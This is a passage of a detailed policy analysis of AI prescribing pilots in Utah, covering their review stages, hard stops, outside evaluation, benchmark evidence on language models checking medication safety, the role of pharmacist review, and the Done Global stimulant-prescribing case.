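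The rule about hospital stays has a similar weakness because dispensing records do not list admissions. Unless Legion can see the patient's chart, it has to rely on the patient to report an admission.

Measuring the miss rate would require information from outside the interview. Legion could have clinicians speak to a random sample of patients soon after the AI had cleared them, and compare the two sets of answers. Some patients would hide their thoughts from the clinician too, so this would still undercount the misses. Hospital records of later self-harm would add evidence, but serious events are rare enough that 1,250 requests might include very few.

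A clinician who approves an ordinary renewal from a queue may not ask about suicide at all, so Legion's questions could find patients whom the usual process would miss. In a video appointment, however, the clinician can also notice slow speech, visible distress or an answer that does not fit what the patient said last month. The service could therefore be safer than a quick approval but less safe than the appointment it lets some patients postpone.

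A patient who discloses suicidal thoughts may still need the antidepressant, and stopping it abruptly could make matters worse, so refusing it is not necessarily the right response. The hard stop is useful mainly because it brings the patient to a clinician, who can assess the danger and decide how many tablets are safe to supply.

### A first prescription without a doctor's diagnosis

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. It is open to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne, who complete a 10-to-15-minute medical questionnaire and photograph their face. According to Holland & Knight, the app scores the acne from images taken at five angles, then selects a treatment from a restricted formulary. The AI can issue both first prescriptions and renewals.

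In a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis, and the patient has usually taken the medicine without serious trouble. For a first acne prescription, Nolla's AI has to decide whether the patient has acne, how severe it is, and which drug to try. Rosacea and some rashes around the mouth can look like acne, and acne treatment may irritate them. The AI also has no earlier dose or record of the patient's reaction to guide its choice.

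Doctors diagnose most acne by looking at the skin, so a Nolla reviewer with clear photographs has much of the information a dermatologist would have in the clinic. Doctronic's reviewers, by contrast, cannot see a patient's potassium level. But Nolla's photographs do not show whether a patient is pregnant or has the irregular periods that might suggest a hormonal cause.

The state has compensated for the harder decision by choosing safer drugs. The formulary has eight medicines, all applied to the skin, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe oral drugs, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. HealthDay quotes Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, as saying that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

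The hard stops cover patients under 18, severe or deep cystic acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment and known reasons to avoid the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds weakened immunity. The app can check acne severity from the photographs but relies on the patient's answers for most of the rest, so it will not stop a woman who does not know she is pregnant.

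Nolla also checks in with patients weekly after treatment starts and moves those who are not improving to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The check-ins could reveal a wrong diagnosis or a badly chosen cream within weeks. Patients can also request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour.

### Nolla's three stages of review

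In the first stage, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends prescriptions directly, and doctors then review all of them weekly. In the third, doctors review at least 10% each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. HealthDay reports that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second 400, but Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the second would cover about 500.

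To advance, Nolla needs an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed hard stops. Its pass mark is lower than Legion's and its first stage is smaller, so barely passing is weaker evidence than it would be for Legion. The ranges below use the same method as before and HealthDay's patient counts, assuming one prescription per patient.

| Gate | Lowest passing score | True agreement rates compatible with it |
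|---|---|---|
| Legion, first stage | 246 of 250 | 96.0% to 99.6% |
| Legion, second stage | 991 of 1,000 | 98.3% to 99.6% |
| Nolla, first stage | 95 of 100 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| Nolla, second stage | 380 of 400 | 92.4% to 96.9% |

A lower pass mark is reasonable for Nolla because two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient without either being wrong, whereas Legion's AI only has to decide whether to continue an existing treatment. Nolla's first stage uses two doctors, so the result also depends on whether both must approve a prescription or only one. If each doctor independently objected to 4% of prescriptions, both would approve about 92%, which fails, but at least one would approve 99.8%, which easily passes.

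The rule against missed hard stops is stronger in principle than anything in Legion's gates, because a high score on easy cases cannot offset a missed hard stop. But it may be tested on only a few cases. If 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. And if a patient conceals a pregnancy, the reviewers will probably never count the prescription as a miss.

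Nolla's only public performance figures come from before the launch. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reported over 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If the 96% comes from those cases, the sampling error would be small, but there could be up to 400 disagreements. The percentage does not distinguish mistaken diagnoses from less important disagreements, such as a choice between two similar gels.

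Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and the company is exploring birth control. Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep" in her commentary on Doctronic, TechTarget reported. Each extension would need its own evidence. Good results with acne creams, for example, would be weak evidence for prescribing contraceptive pills, some of which raise the risk of blood clots and call for a blood pressure check.

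### How the pharmacist fits into Nolla's service

Nolla labels each AI-initiated prescription as AI-initiated in the prescription record, next to the overseeing doctor's national identification number. The pharmacist can therefore see that software chose the treatment and can contact the company's clinicians with questions.

A pharmacist has less to check a first acne prescription against than a renewal, because there is no earlier prescription for the drug. An allergy or another skin treatment on the patient's profile might raise a concern, but a new patient may have no profile at that pharmacy. The pharmacist will seldom know whether the diagnosis is correct. Seeing the patient's face could help, but only if the patient comes to the counter, and KSL reports that prescriptions can also go directly to patients.

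Some of the medicines are compounded, or mixed to order by a pharmacy, and cost about $50 a month on top of about $5 for the app. If Nolla receives part of the $50, it has a financial reason to recommend a compounded cream even when a standard product would do. A pharmacist at a pharmacy unconnected to Nolla would be better placed to suggest a cheaper alternative, such as one of the acne drugs sold without a prescription.

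### Outside evaluators and the two health systems

FOX 13 linked Mark Sendak, a physician who heads Vega Health, to the network of outside evaluators that Utah announced in October. Vega Health says in a press release that it licenses AI models to health systems through a marketplace. Sendak therefore knows how hospitals test such tools, but his company also stands to gain if hospitals and regulators accept more of them. It therefore matters who pays the evaluators and whether they will publish their findings.

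The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires evaluators to vet new proposals before approval. Once a pilot such as Nolla's is running, auditing firms and academic health organisations review its decision logs and try to get past its safeguards. They could find hard stops that failed, or groups of patients for whom the AI performs badly. However, the logs they receive do not identify patients, so they cannot check medical records for information a patient left out.

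Nolla must also report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and restores full physician review. This automatic response is firmer than letting the state decide what to do after each incident, but it still depends on Nolla learning of the event.

Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, signed separate master agreements in October. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the agreements cover data privacy and AI governance, and that the two systems will test AI tools and report their findings to the state. They had not chosen specific uses at the time, and the agreements do not require them to check Nolla's or Legion's decisions.

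But both companies hold full charts for their own patients, so either could run the comparison with complete records that the Doctronic pilot lacks. State officials hope that other states will recognise Utah's evaluations, so a flaw that those evaluations missed could also affect patients elsewhere.

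## Tests of automated medication checks

Safety screens such as Doctronic's use both fixed rules, which compare a prescription with a drug database, and an AI model that judges the case as a whole. The Utah data have no independent answer key. Researchers elsewhere have tested both kinds of software on cases that have one, although some of the keys have problems.

### What fixed rules catch and miss

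A rule-based screen first looks up the drug in a database that lists its usual doses, the medicines it interacts with and the conditions that make it unsafe. It then reads the patient's details from labelled fields, such as age, allergies and current medicines, and compares them with the drug's entry. A match produces an alert, usually with a severity level. A simplified rule for apixaban, the blood thinner discussed earlier, might be:

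if age ≥ 80 and creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL and dose = 5 mg twice a day, then alert

A rule gives the same result every time given the same data, and a pharmacist can trace an alert to its source. Rules therefore suit checks for dose limits, duplicate drugs and known interactions. But a rule can use only the data fields written into it. If the creatinine field is empty, the software gives no alert unless its designers have written another rule for missing results.

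Automated checks can miss facts recorded in doctors' notes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a rule system that a hospital had maintained for more than 20 years in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*. The system missed every problem caused by a patient's special circumstances, such as frailty or poor kidney function, because the relevant facts were rarely in its structured fields.

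*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a customised system whose alerts were mostly correct in content but often irrelevant to the patient's situation.

### Why clinicians override most alerts

Rule-based alerts can reduce medication errors. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites reductions of as much as 81% among hospital inpatients. But clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see. In a systematic review of 44 studies of responses to drug-interaction alerts, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed link this to alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many warnings. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites override rates for interaction alerts of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. In one health system, clinicians overrode 98% of the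 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023, according to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*.

Clinicians can have a high override rate even when they review alerts carefully. At one medical centre cited in the review of shared decision support, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found that 92% of these were clinically insignificant. A clinician who read every alert carefully would override about 44 and act on the four that mattered. A clinician who dismissed 92% of alerts at random, without reading them, would have the same override rate but would act on only about one important alert in every three admissions. Evaluators can distinguish the two only by checking which alerts were overridden.

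Hospitals can reduce the problem by interrupting clinicians only when the danger is serious. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription in 96.9% of 3,427 cases, warnings in 54.2% of 68,341, and reminders in 1% of 52,146. The hospital reserved mandatory alerts for the clearest problems, so the strength of the alert explains only part of the difference.

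Alerts that use a specific fact about the patient also do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings (63%), but the rate was 40% when the patient had taken a drug of this type before and 96% when the patient had not. Previous use may be good evidence that a patient tolerates a drug, or it may only make the prescription look routine. Every renewal request comes from a patient who has used the drug before, so clinicians may be especially ready to dismiss warnings about renewals.

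An AI renewal service is not subject to alert fatigue and can turn any alert into a hard stop or an escalation. Escalation moves the burden to doctors, who may start approving cases without much thought if most of them turn out to be harmless.

### How a language model reads a case

A language model can check medications without a separate rule for each problem. The service converts the patient's record or interview into text and adds instructions. The model then writes a list of problems and suggested actions. It can combine facts that no rule writer thought to connect, and infer from a note about repeated falls that a patient is frail. But it can misstate a fact about a drug or give different answers to the same case.

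Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested an OpenAI model on the records of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, England. An experienced clinician judged that 206 of them had a medication problem that needed action. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%. It also wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71, so its specificity (the share of problem-free patients it did not flag) was 83%.

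The model was much worse at working out what to do. Its answer was fully correct for only 130 patients (47%). Most of its mistakes came from poor judgement about the patient's situation, and 14% came from wrong facts. For example, it recommended restarting every heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier. It also treated two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate when the patient needed both tablets to make up her dose, even though its instructions had warned that doctors often prescribe this way. Among the factual errors, it described one brand of heart medicine as containing a blood thinner in one case and as an opioid in another.

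For a renewal screen, detecting a problem matters more than suggesting the right remedy, because a doctor decides what to do after an escalation. The 100% detection figure is therefore more relevant, but it is probably too high. The clinician saw the model's findings while reviewing each record and could have overlooked the same problems. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged 96% of the patients it had flagged the first time, but cleared only 63% of those it had cleared. From these rates they calculated that the model's consistency would support about 88% agreement with the clinician. Actual agreement was 96%, and they attribute the gap to the model's answers influencing the clinician.

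### Language models against clinical pharmacists

The most direct comparison with pharmacists comes from a written exam. In *HUMAN-LEVEL AND BEYOND*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, RxBench, from Chinese training textbooks for clinical pharmacists. Its 2,259 questions cover 14 types of prescription error, from wrong doses to missing allergy tests. The researchers tested 18 models, then gave 27 hospital pharmacists a 100-question version to complete in two hours without reference books.

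| Type of question | Number | Pharmacists, average by rank | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct option | 51 | 83–90% correct | 94% correct |
| Several correct options | 10 | 20–23% correct | 80% correct |
| Written review of a prescription | 39 | 0.25–0.32 out of 1 | 0.43 out of 1 |

The best models beat the pharmacists on all three types of question. On the single-answer questions, the best models got 48 out of 51 right (94%), only two more than the most senior pharmacists' 46 (90%). The gap was large on questions with several correct options, but there were only ten of these.

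The written reviews are closest to a pharmacist's work, since the reviewer has to find the problem without a list of options. An answer that named the wrong type of error scored zero. Otherwise the score was

0.4 × score for the type of error + 0.6 × score for the proposed correction

The best model earned less than half the available marks, and the pharmacists less than a third. The marking may partly explain the low scores, because software compared each correction with the textbook's answer and a sensible alternative could lose marks. The pharmacists also could not use the databases they use at work, and the models may have been trained on the same textbooks. The results are good evidence that leading models match what hospital pharmacists can recall about prescription errors under time pressure, but weaker evidence of how the models would perform on real requests, where nobody has selected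 the relevant facts in advance.

### Choosing a safe drug in a simulated consultation

Language models did much worse when they had to notice a risk while choosing a treatment. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,443 generated conversations between a doctor and a patient. In 1,063 of them, a particular drug was unsafe because of a condition the patient had, and in the other 1,380, because it interacted with a medicine the patient took. The model then chose between a drug that did not treat the complaint, an effective but unsafe drug, and an effective and safe one.

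DeepSeek-R1, the best of the eight models, chose the safe drug in 59% of cases where the patient's condition made a drug unsafe and 38% of cases where a drug interaction did. The eight models averaged 44% and 28%. Guessing would give 33%, so the average for interactions was worse than chance. A likely reason is that the unsafe drug suited the patient's symptoms, so a model that overlooked the patient's other medicine would tend to choose it.

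The test may exaggerate the weakness. Another AI model helped select the cases, and the researchers treated a drug as safe if their database did not list the relevant risk, so some answers counted as correct may be wrong. The researchers did not test humans for comparison, so it is unclear how a doctor would have scored. The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

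In RxBench's written reviews, Yang and colleagues told each model to look for errors and gave it a list of error types. In RxSafeBench, the model had to choose the most appropriate medicine and consider safety without being prompted. A service can make the task easier by running a separate check after the AI has reached its decision. This matters more for Nolla's first prescriptions, where the AI chooses the drug, than for renewals.

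### Combining a model with a drug database

PharmGraph-Auditor, a system by Zhu and colleagues, splits prescription checking between a model and fixed rules. The model first breaks a prescription into small checks, such as whether the dose suits the patient's kidneys. Fixed rules turn each check into a database query, so the model cannot invent a dose limit. The software then selects the database entry that best fits the patient, and the model writes a report that links each finding to the source text.

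The researchers tested the system on 100 real hospital records, with five checks for each. Of the 500 checks, 37 involved a real problem. The researchers compared the system with the hospital's old rule-based software and with a senior pharmacist who worked from memory. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Reviewer | Problems found, of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
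| Pharmacist, from memory | 17 (46%) | 0 |
| Old rule-based software | 25 (68%) | 23 |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 (70%) | 9 |

The new system found only one more problem than the old software, so its main advantage was that it raised 14 fewer false alarms. Many of its remaining false alarms came from ordinary hospital routines. For instance, it flagged saline used to flush a drip because the patient had no illness that saline treats.

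The answer key favoured the new system because the same pharmacist produced the key in a second review, with help from the system's own database. The test therefore could not count problems that both the pharmacist and the database missed. The pharmacist's score from memory is also weak evidence of how pharmacists perform in normal practice, when they can look things up.

In a separate test on more than 1,000 prescriptions with errors inserted by an AI model, PharmGraph-Auditor found 95% of the errors. Removing the step-by-step checks reduced this to 76%, and removing the drug database as well reduced it to 52%. The full system found only 70% of errors in real records, which is a reason to distrust high scores on artificial tests.

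In *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*, Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026) propose a similar combination of fixed safety rules, document retrieval and a language model. They have not tested the system, which would only advise clinicians, who would make every decision.

### Setting the threshold

Every screen trades missed cases against needless escalations, and a larger share of its flags are wrong when unsuitable requests are rare. In Normand and colleagues' sample, 74% of patients had a problem, and 206 of the model's 218 flags (94%) were right. The invented telehealth service described earlier received 10,000 renewal requests, of which 300 were unsuitable. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag all 300, but also about 1,640 of the 9,700 suitable requests, so only 15% of its flags would be right.

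To see the effect of moving the threshold, suppose that the screen gives each request a risk score and escalates those above a threshold t. Scores for suitable requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for unsuitable requests follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

share of unsuitable requests caught = Φ(2 − t)

share of suitable requests escalated = 1 − Φ(t)

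where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Threshold | Unsuitable requests caught, of 300 | Needless escalations, of 9,700 | Share of escalations that were needed | Extra needless escalations for each extra case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 150 | 221 | 40% | – |
| 1.5 | 207 | 648 | 24% | 7 |
| 1.0 | 252 | 1,539 | 14% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 280 | 2,993 | 9% | 53 |
| 0 | 293 | 4,850 | 6% | 140 |

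Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 catches 57 more unsuitable requests, with about seven needless escalations for each one caught. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 catches only 13 more, with 140 needless escalations for each. Whether the extra escalations are worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsuitable prescription would do and how much harm a delay would do. Twenty patients might reasonably wait a day so that a doctor can stop one dangerous renewal of a blood thinner, but the same delay makes little sense for a mild skin cream. A service could therefore set a different threshold for each drug.

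The lowest threshold may not be the safest. At a threshold of 1, doctors receive about 1,800 cases and stop 202 if they recognise 80% of the unsuitable ones. At a threshold of 0, they receive about 5,100 cases, nearly all of them harmless, and would stop only 176 if alert fatigue cut their recognition rate to 60%.

In Utah, doctors judged most escalations appropriate, partly because they thought far more requests needed attention than the 3% assumed here. If later patients have simpler cases, a larger share of the same AI's escalations will be needless.

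### A model that interrupts only for serious concerns

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tested a language model in everyday care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model reviews the record so far and returns a colour:

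- green for no concern
- yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read
- red for a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

Penda adjusted the alert thresholds by trial and error. Early versions produced too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so the team relaxed that standard but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

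Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool, and the study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, treatment errors were 13% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). That is about 7 fewer visits with an error per 100, which implies that the error rate fell from roughly 57% to 49%. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common. OpenAI funded the study and several of its staff were co-authors, but the blinded ratings give some protection against bias.

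The benefit depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them, and made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%.

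The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the model's final verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Some of these reported errors reflect differences of opinion, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance. Even so, a service that acted on every green result without a clinician's review would have let many questionable treatments through.

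About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

### The later randomised trial

In a 2025 trial at Penda designed to measure patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

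Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit but could not rule out a modest one. Treatment plans and records were better with the tool, which fits the earlier reduction in errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that detecting a modest improvement in outcomes in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients.

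The trial also shows that much of an alert's benefit can be lost when clinicians don't fully follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. They rated 4% of the alerts as unsafe or inappropriate, and in those cases it is useful that clinicians can refuse the advice.

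Penda's patients also differ from people renewing long-term medicines. In the trial, 60% had a fever or an infection and only 1.5% were over 55. The 2025 study excluded visits to the clinics' blood-pressure programme. A clinician saw every patient in person. Both studies tested whether a model can improve a clinician's decision, whereas the later phases of the Utah pilots let the AI make the decision.

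### Wrong answers, missing records and later harm

The three prescription benchmarks gave the software a finished case. Even in RxSafeBench, the conversation had already taken place and included the risk, stated or implied. An AI renewal service has to get the facts from patients first, and their answers may be wrong. Researchers could test how well it does this by hiring actors to play patients who, for example, mention ibuprofen only if the AI asks directly about painkillers.

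Testing on real records does not solve the problem if the answer key has the same gaps as the records. The English records contained no free-text notes, and the clinician who judged the model had only the information given to the model. Penda's safety reports include three incidents in which the tool could not have helped, because nobody had entered the necessary details or the patient left before care was complete.

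PharmGraph-Auditor partly addresses this problem. If a drug's dose depends on kidney function and the record has no kidney result, the system reports an information gap instead of approving the dose. In the hypothetical apixaban renewal, that would be enough to send the patient to a doctor. But Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the system found such gaps, and the number could be large. At the Mayo Clinic practices described earlier, 54% of requests for blood-pressure medicines had overdue monitoring, so a screen that escalated every request with overdue monitoring would send more than half of them to a doctor.

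Only the Penda studies followed patients after the prescription. Normand and colleagues asked a clinician to estimate the harm if someone carried out the model's mistaken recommendations without review. The clinician expected no harm from 48% of the mistakes, mild harm from 44%, moderate harm from 7.5% and possibly severe harm from one mistake. These estimates cover one set of recommendations, many of them to change a treatment. In a renewal, the main danger is instead that a treatment continues when it should change, and the harm may not appear until well after the 14 days that the Penda trial covered.

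## Pharmacist review: trials, daily practice and the Done Global case

In the later phases of Utah's pilots, the pharmacist will be the only person who looks at most AI-authorised prescriptions before the patient takes the medicine. Pharmacists do stop bad prescriptions. When Done Global, an online company, supplied stimulants to patients who should not have had them, pharmacies were among the first to refuse to fill its prescriptions. But pharmacists also miss many errors they could have seen, and they have little reason to suspect a routine renewal.

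### What arrives at the pharmacy

A Doctronic renewal looks like any other electronic prescription except for the AI label, and it names one of the company's physicians as the prescriber. The pharmacy can confirm that the physician is licensed, but this does not show that the physician has considered the patient.

The pharmacist can compare the order with the patient's profile at that pharmacy and with alerts from the pharmacy's software, and can question a patient who comes to the counter. But the pharmacist does not have the AI's interview with the patient. The terms described earlier require a label and a way to reach a doctor, and do not mention a summary of the patient's answers. If a patient had told the AI about a painkiller bought at a supermarket, the pharmacist would have to ask about it again.

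The pharmacist then has several choices:

- fill the prescription
- question the patient and decide afterwards
- call the original prescriber or Doctronic's physicians
- escalate the case to a Doctronic physician
- refuse to supply the medicine

A refusal protects the patient only if the next person who handles the request learns the reason for it. If one pharmacy turns a patient away, the patient can try another, where the staff may not know about the first pharmacist's concern.

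Limited time constrains all of these choices. At a hypothetical rate of 20 prescriptions an hour, a pharmacist has three minutes for each, including any conversation with the patient. A ten-minute call about one renewal uses up the time for three others. Escalating every doubtful case therefore leaves less time for other patients, even when the company answers promptly.

Utah hopes AI renewals will save pharmacies time, because staff can spend hours asking clinics for new authorisations. David Nau, the pharmacy professor, doubts they will save much. He told Drug Topics that many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and that the pharmacy will probably keep contacting their usual doctor.

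### Approving a renewal and objecting to one

In Utah's design, as in any pharmacy, a pharmacist decides whether to hand over the medicine, but this decision approves only the supply. The AI has already decided that treatment should continue, and the order arrives as a valid prescription, so the pharmacist needs a reason to stop it.

If the state required a pharmacist to approve each renewal, no prescription would exist until the pharmacist agreed to it. The pharmacist would need a reason to say yes, and could insist on seeing the interview or a test result first. The service would also have a record of who approved each renewal and on what information.

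Requiring pharmacists' approval could make them more attentive, but it would not by itself give them more information. In the hypothetical service described earlier, the automated screen let through 150 unsuitable requests, including 100 that were unsuitable because of facts unavailable to any of the checks. Suppose that no doctor reviews these 150 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and that the pharmacist catches 30% of the detectable problems.

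| Arrangement (invented figures) | Unsuitable renewals stopped, of 150 | Unsuitable renewals supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist may object, as in Utah | 15 | 135 |
| Required approval doubles the catch rate to 60% | 30 | 120 |
| Pharmacist may object and has the missing facts | 45 | 105 |
| Required approval at 60%, with the missing facts | 90 | 60 |

In this example, giving an ordinary pharmacist the missing facts prevents more unsuitable renewals than doubling the pharmacist's vigilance. A different split between hidden and visible problems could reverse that result. The two changes reinforce each other, since a careful reviewer gains more from good information than a hurried one does.

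### How many errors pharmacists catch

Yang and colleagues cite a study at a children's hospital in which clinical pharmacists found at least one prescribing error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. This shows that review can find many problems, but the figure does not measure the share of errors caught, because it leaves out those the pharmacists missed. Finding errors is also much easier in this setting than in a community pharmacy. Hospital pharmacists can usually read the chart, and children leaving hospital often have new medicines and weight-based doses, which create more chances for error than a blood-pressure tablet that an adult has taken for five years.

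To measure a catch rate, researchers need prescriptions they already know to be wrong. For *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (2016), *Chicago Tribune* reporters tested 255 Chicago-area pharmacies with pairs of prescriptions for drugs that are dangerous together. In 52% of cases, the pharmacy sold both drugs without a warning. The failure rate was 30% at Walgreens and 72% at independent pharmacies, so how a pharmacy organises its work probably matters a great deal.

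This was a fairly easy test for pharmacists, because the same pharmacy had both prescriptions and ordinary software can detect a known interaction. An AI renewal that is unsafe because of an overdue kidney test would be harder to catch. But the test is now ten years old, and the chains involved promised changes after it, so current rates may be better.

Workload is one reason why pharmacists miss visible problems. Malone, Abarca, Skrepnek and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist Workload and Pharmacy Characteristics Associated With the Dispensing of Potentially Clinically Important Drug-Drug Interactions*, compared US pharmacies with different workloads. For each additional prescription that a pharmacist handled per hour, the risk of dispensing a potentially harmful combination was about 3% higher. If that relationship held over a wide range, a pharmacist handling 20 an hour would have a risk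 34% higher than one handling 10, because

1.03^10 ≈ 1.34

The study was observational, and busy pharmacies may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a pharmacist can take on a new review task without losing some accuracy elsewhere. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where AI may add to pharmacists' work if they must verify a growing number of recommendations on top of their existing duties. The researchers want institutions to assess this before introducing the technology.

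Pharmacist review may be weaker still because unsuitable renewals are rare. In the invented service, fewer than 2% of the renewals that reach the pharmacy are unsuitable. A pharmacist who sees one AI renewal a week would see about one unsuitable case a year, and might never find out if they missed it. They would therefore have little chance to learn what this AI tends to get wrong.

### Pharmacists working with a language model

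Software might help pharmacists as well as prescribers. Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Huang and others in which ChatGPT scored 5.23 for reviewing prescriptions, compared with 9.90 for licensed pharmacists. The gap was smaller for answering patients' questions about medicines, where ChatGPT scored 8.77 and the pharmacists 9.50. By 2025, the best models outscored hospital pharmacists on the RxBench exam described earlier.

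For a pharmacy, it is more useful to know whether a pharmacist does better with a model than without one. Ong and colleagues studied this in *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems for Medication Safety in 12 Clinical Specialties* (2024). They wrote 23 complex cases containing 61 prescribing errors and gave the model reference documents to consult. According to Yang and colleagues, the pharmacist and the model together reached an accuracy of 54.1%, or 33 of the 61 errors.

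The same group then ran a larger version, published in *Cell Reports Medicine* in 2025, with 91 errors in 40 cases from 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with the model again did better than the model alone, but their accuracy was only 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was about 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist without the model. The cases were deliberately difficult and full of errors, so the results are of little use for estimating false alarms among routine renewals.

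Amazon Pharmacy tested a narrower use in its own business. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that checks dosing directions such as "take one tablet by mouth twice a day". A small language model picks out the parts of the prescriber's instruction, such as the dose, route and frequency. Fixed pharmacy rules then assemble the directions for the label, and the system stops if something is missing or contradictory.

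In a test on 1,200 past prescriptions, two systems that relied more heavily on language models than MEDIC produced about 1.5 and 4.4 times as many near misses as it did. A near miss here is a wrong direction that someone catches before the medicine reaches the patient. When Amazon put MEDIC into use, near misses fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%).

MEDIC removes some errors before they reach the pharmacist, which leaves more time for judgement. But it checks whether the label matches the prescriber's instruction, so it would pass a correctly written direction for a drug the patient should have stopped taking. An AI renewal service copies an existing dose, so it needs much more help identifying drugs that should be stopped than catching errors in the directions.

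These experiments also differ from Utah's arrangement in what the pharmacist receives. Ong's pharmacists used a model to look for errors, while a Utah pharmacist receives a model's finished decision on whether to renew. To get a similar benefit, the service could send the pharmacist the patient's answers and a list of missing facts, such as "no kidney result since 2024", and leave out the AI's recommendation. This would also reduce automation bias.

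### How Done Global constrained its prescribers

Done Global, based in California, sold subscriptions for the diagnosis and treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Human clinicians, not an AI, signed its prescriptions for Adderall and other stimulants, but like the Utah services, the company combined software that handled renewal requests with remote prescribers and outside pharmacies. Its history shows how little protection a clinician's signature can provide and how far pharmacies can compensate.

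The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Ruthia He* (2024), alleges that the company's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody, restricted the information available to prescribers, kept first appointments under 30 minutes, and told prescribers to prescribe stimulants even to patients who did not qualify. The company paid prescribers according to the number of patients for whom they wrote prescriptions each month and paid nothing for consultations after the first. The purpose, in the founder's words, was to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up".

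A policy of "bridge prescriptions" transferred patients to prescribers who wrote their next prescription without ever having examined them, in person or by video.

Prosecutors later presented evidence of these practices at trial. The IRS's sentencing announcement, *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), reports that the company fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not take part, while others earned up to $60,000 a month. Clinicians could not discharge patients, and the company ignored relatives who reported that a patient had psychosis or bipolar disorder. Three mothers testified that they had tried to warn the company.

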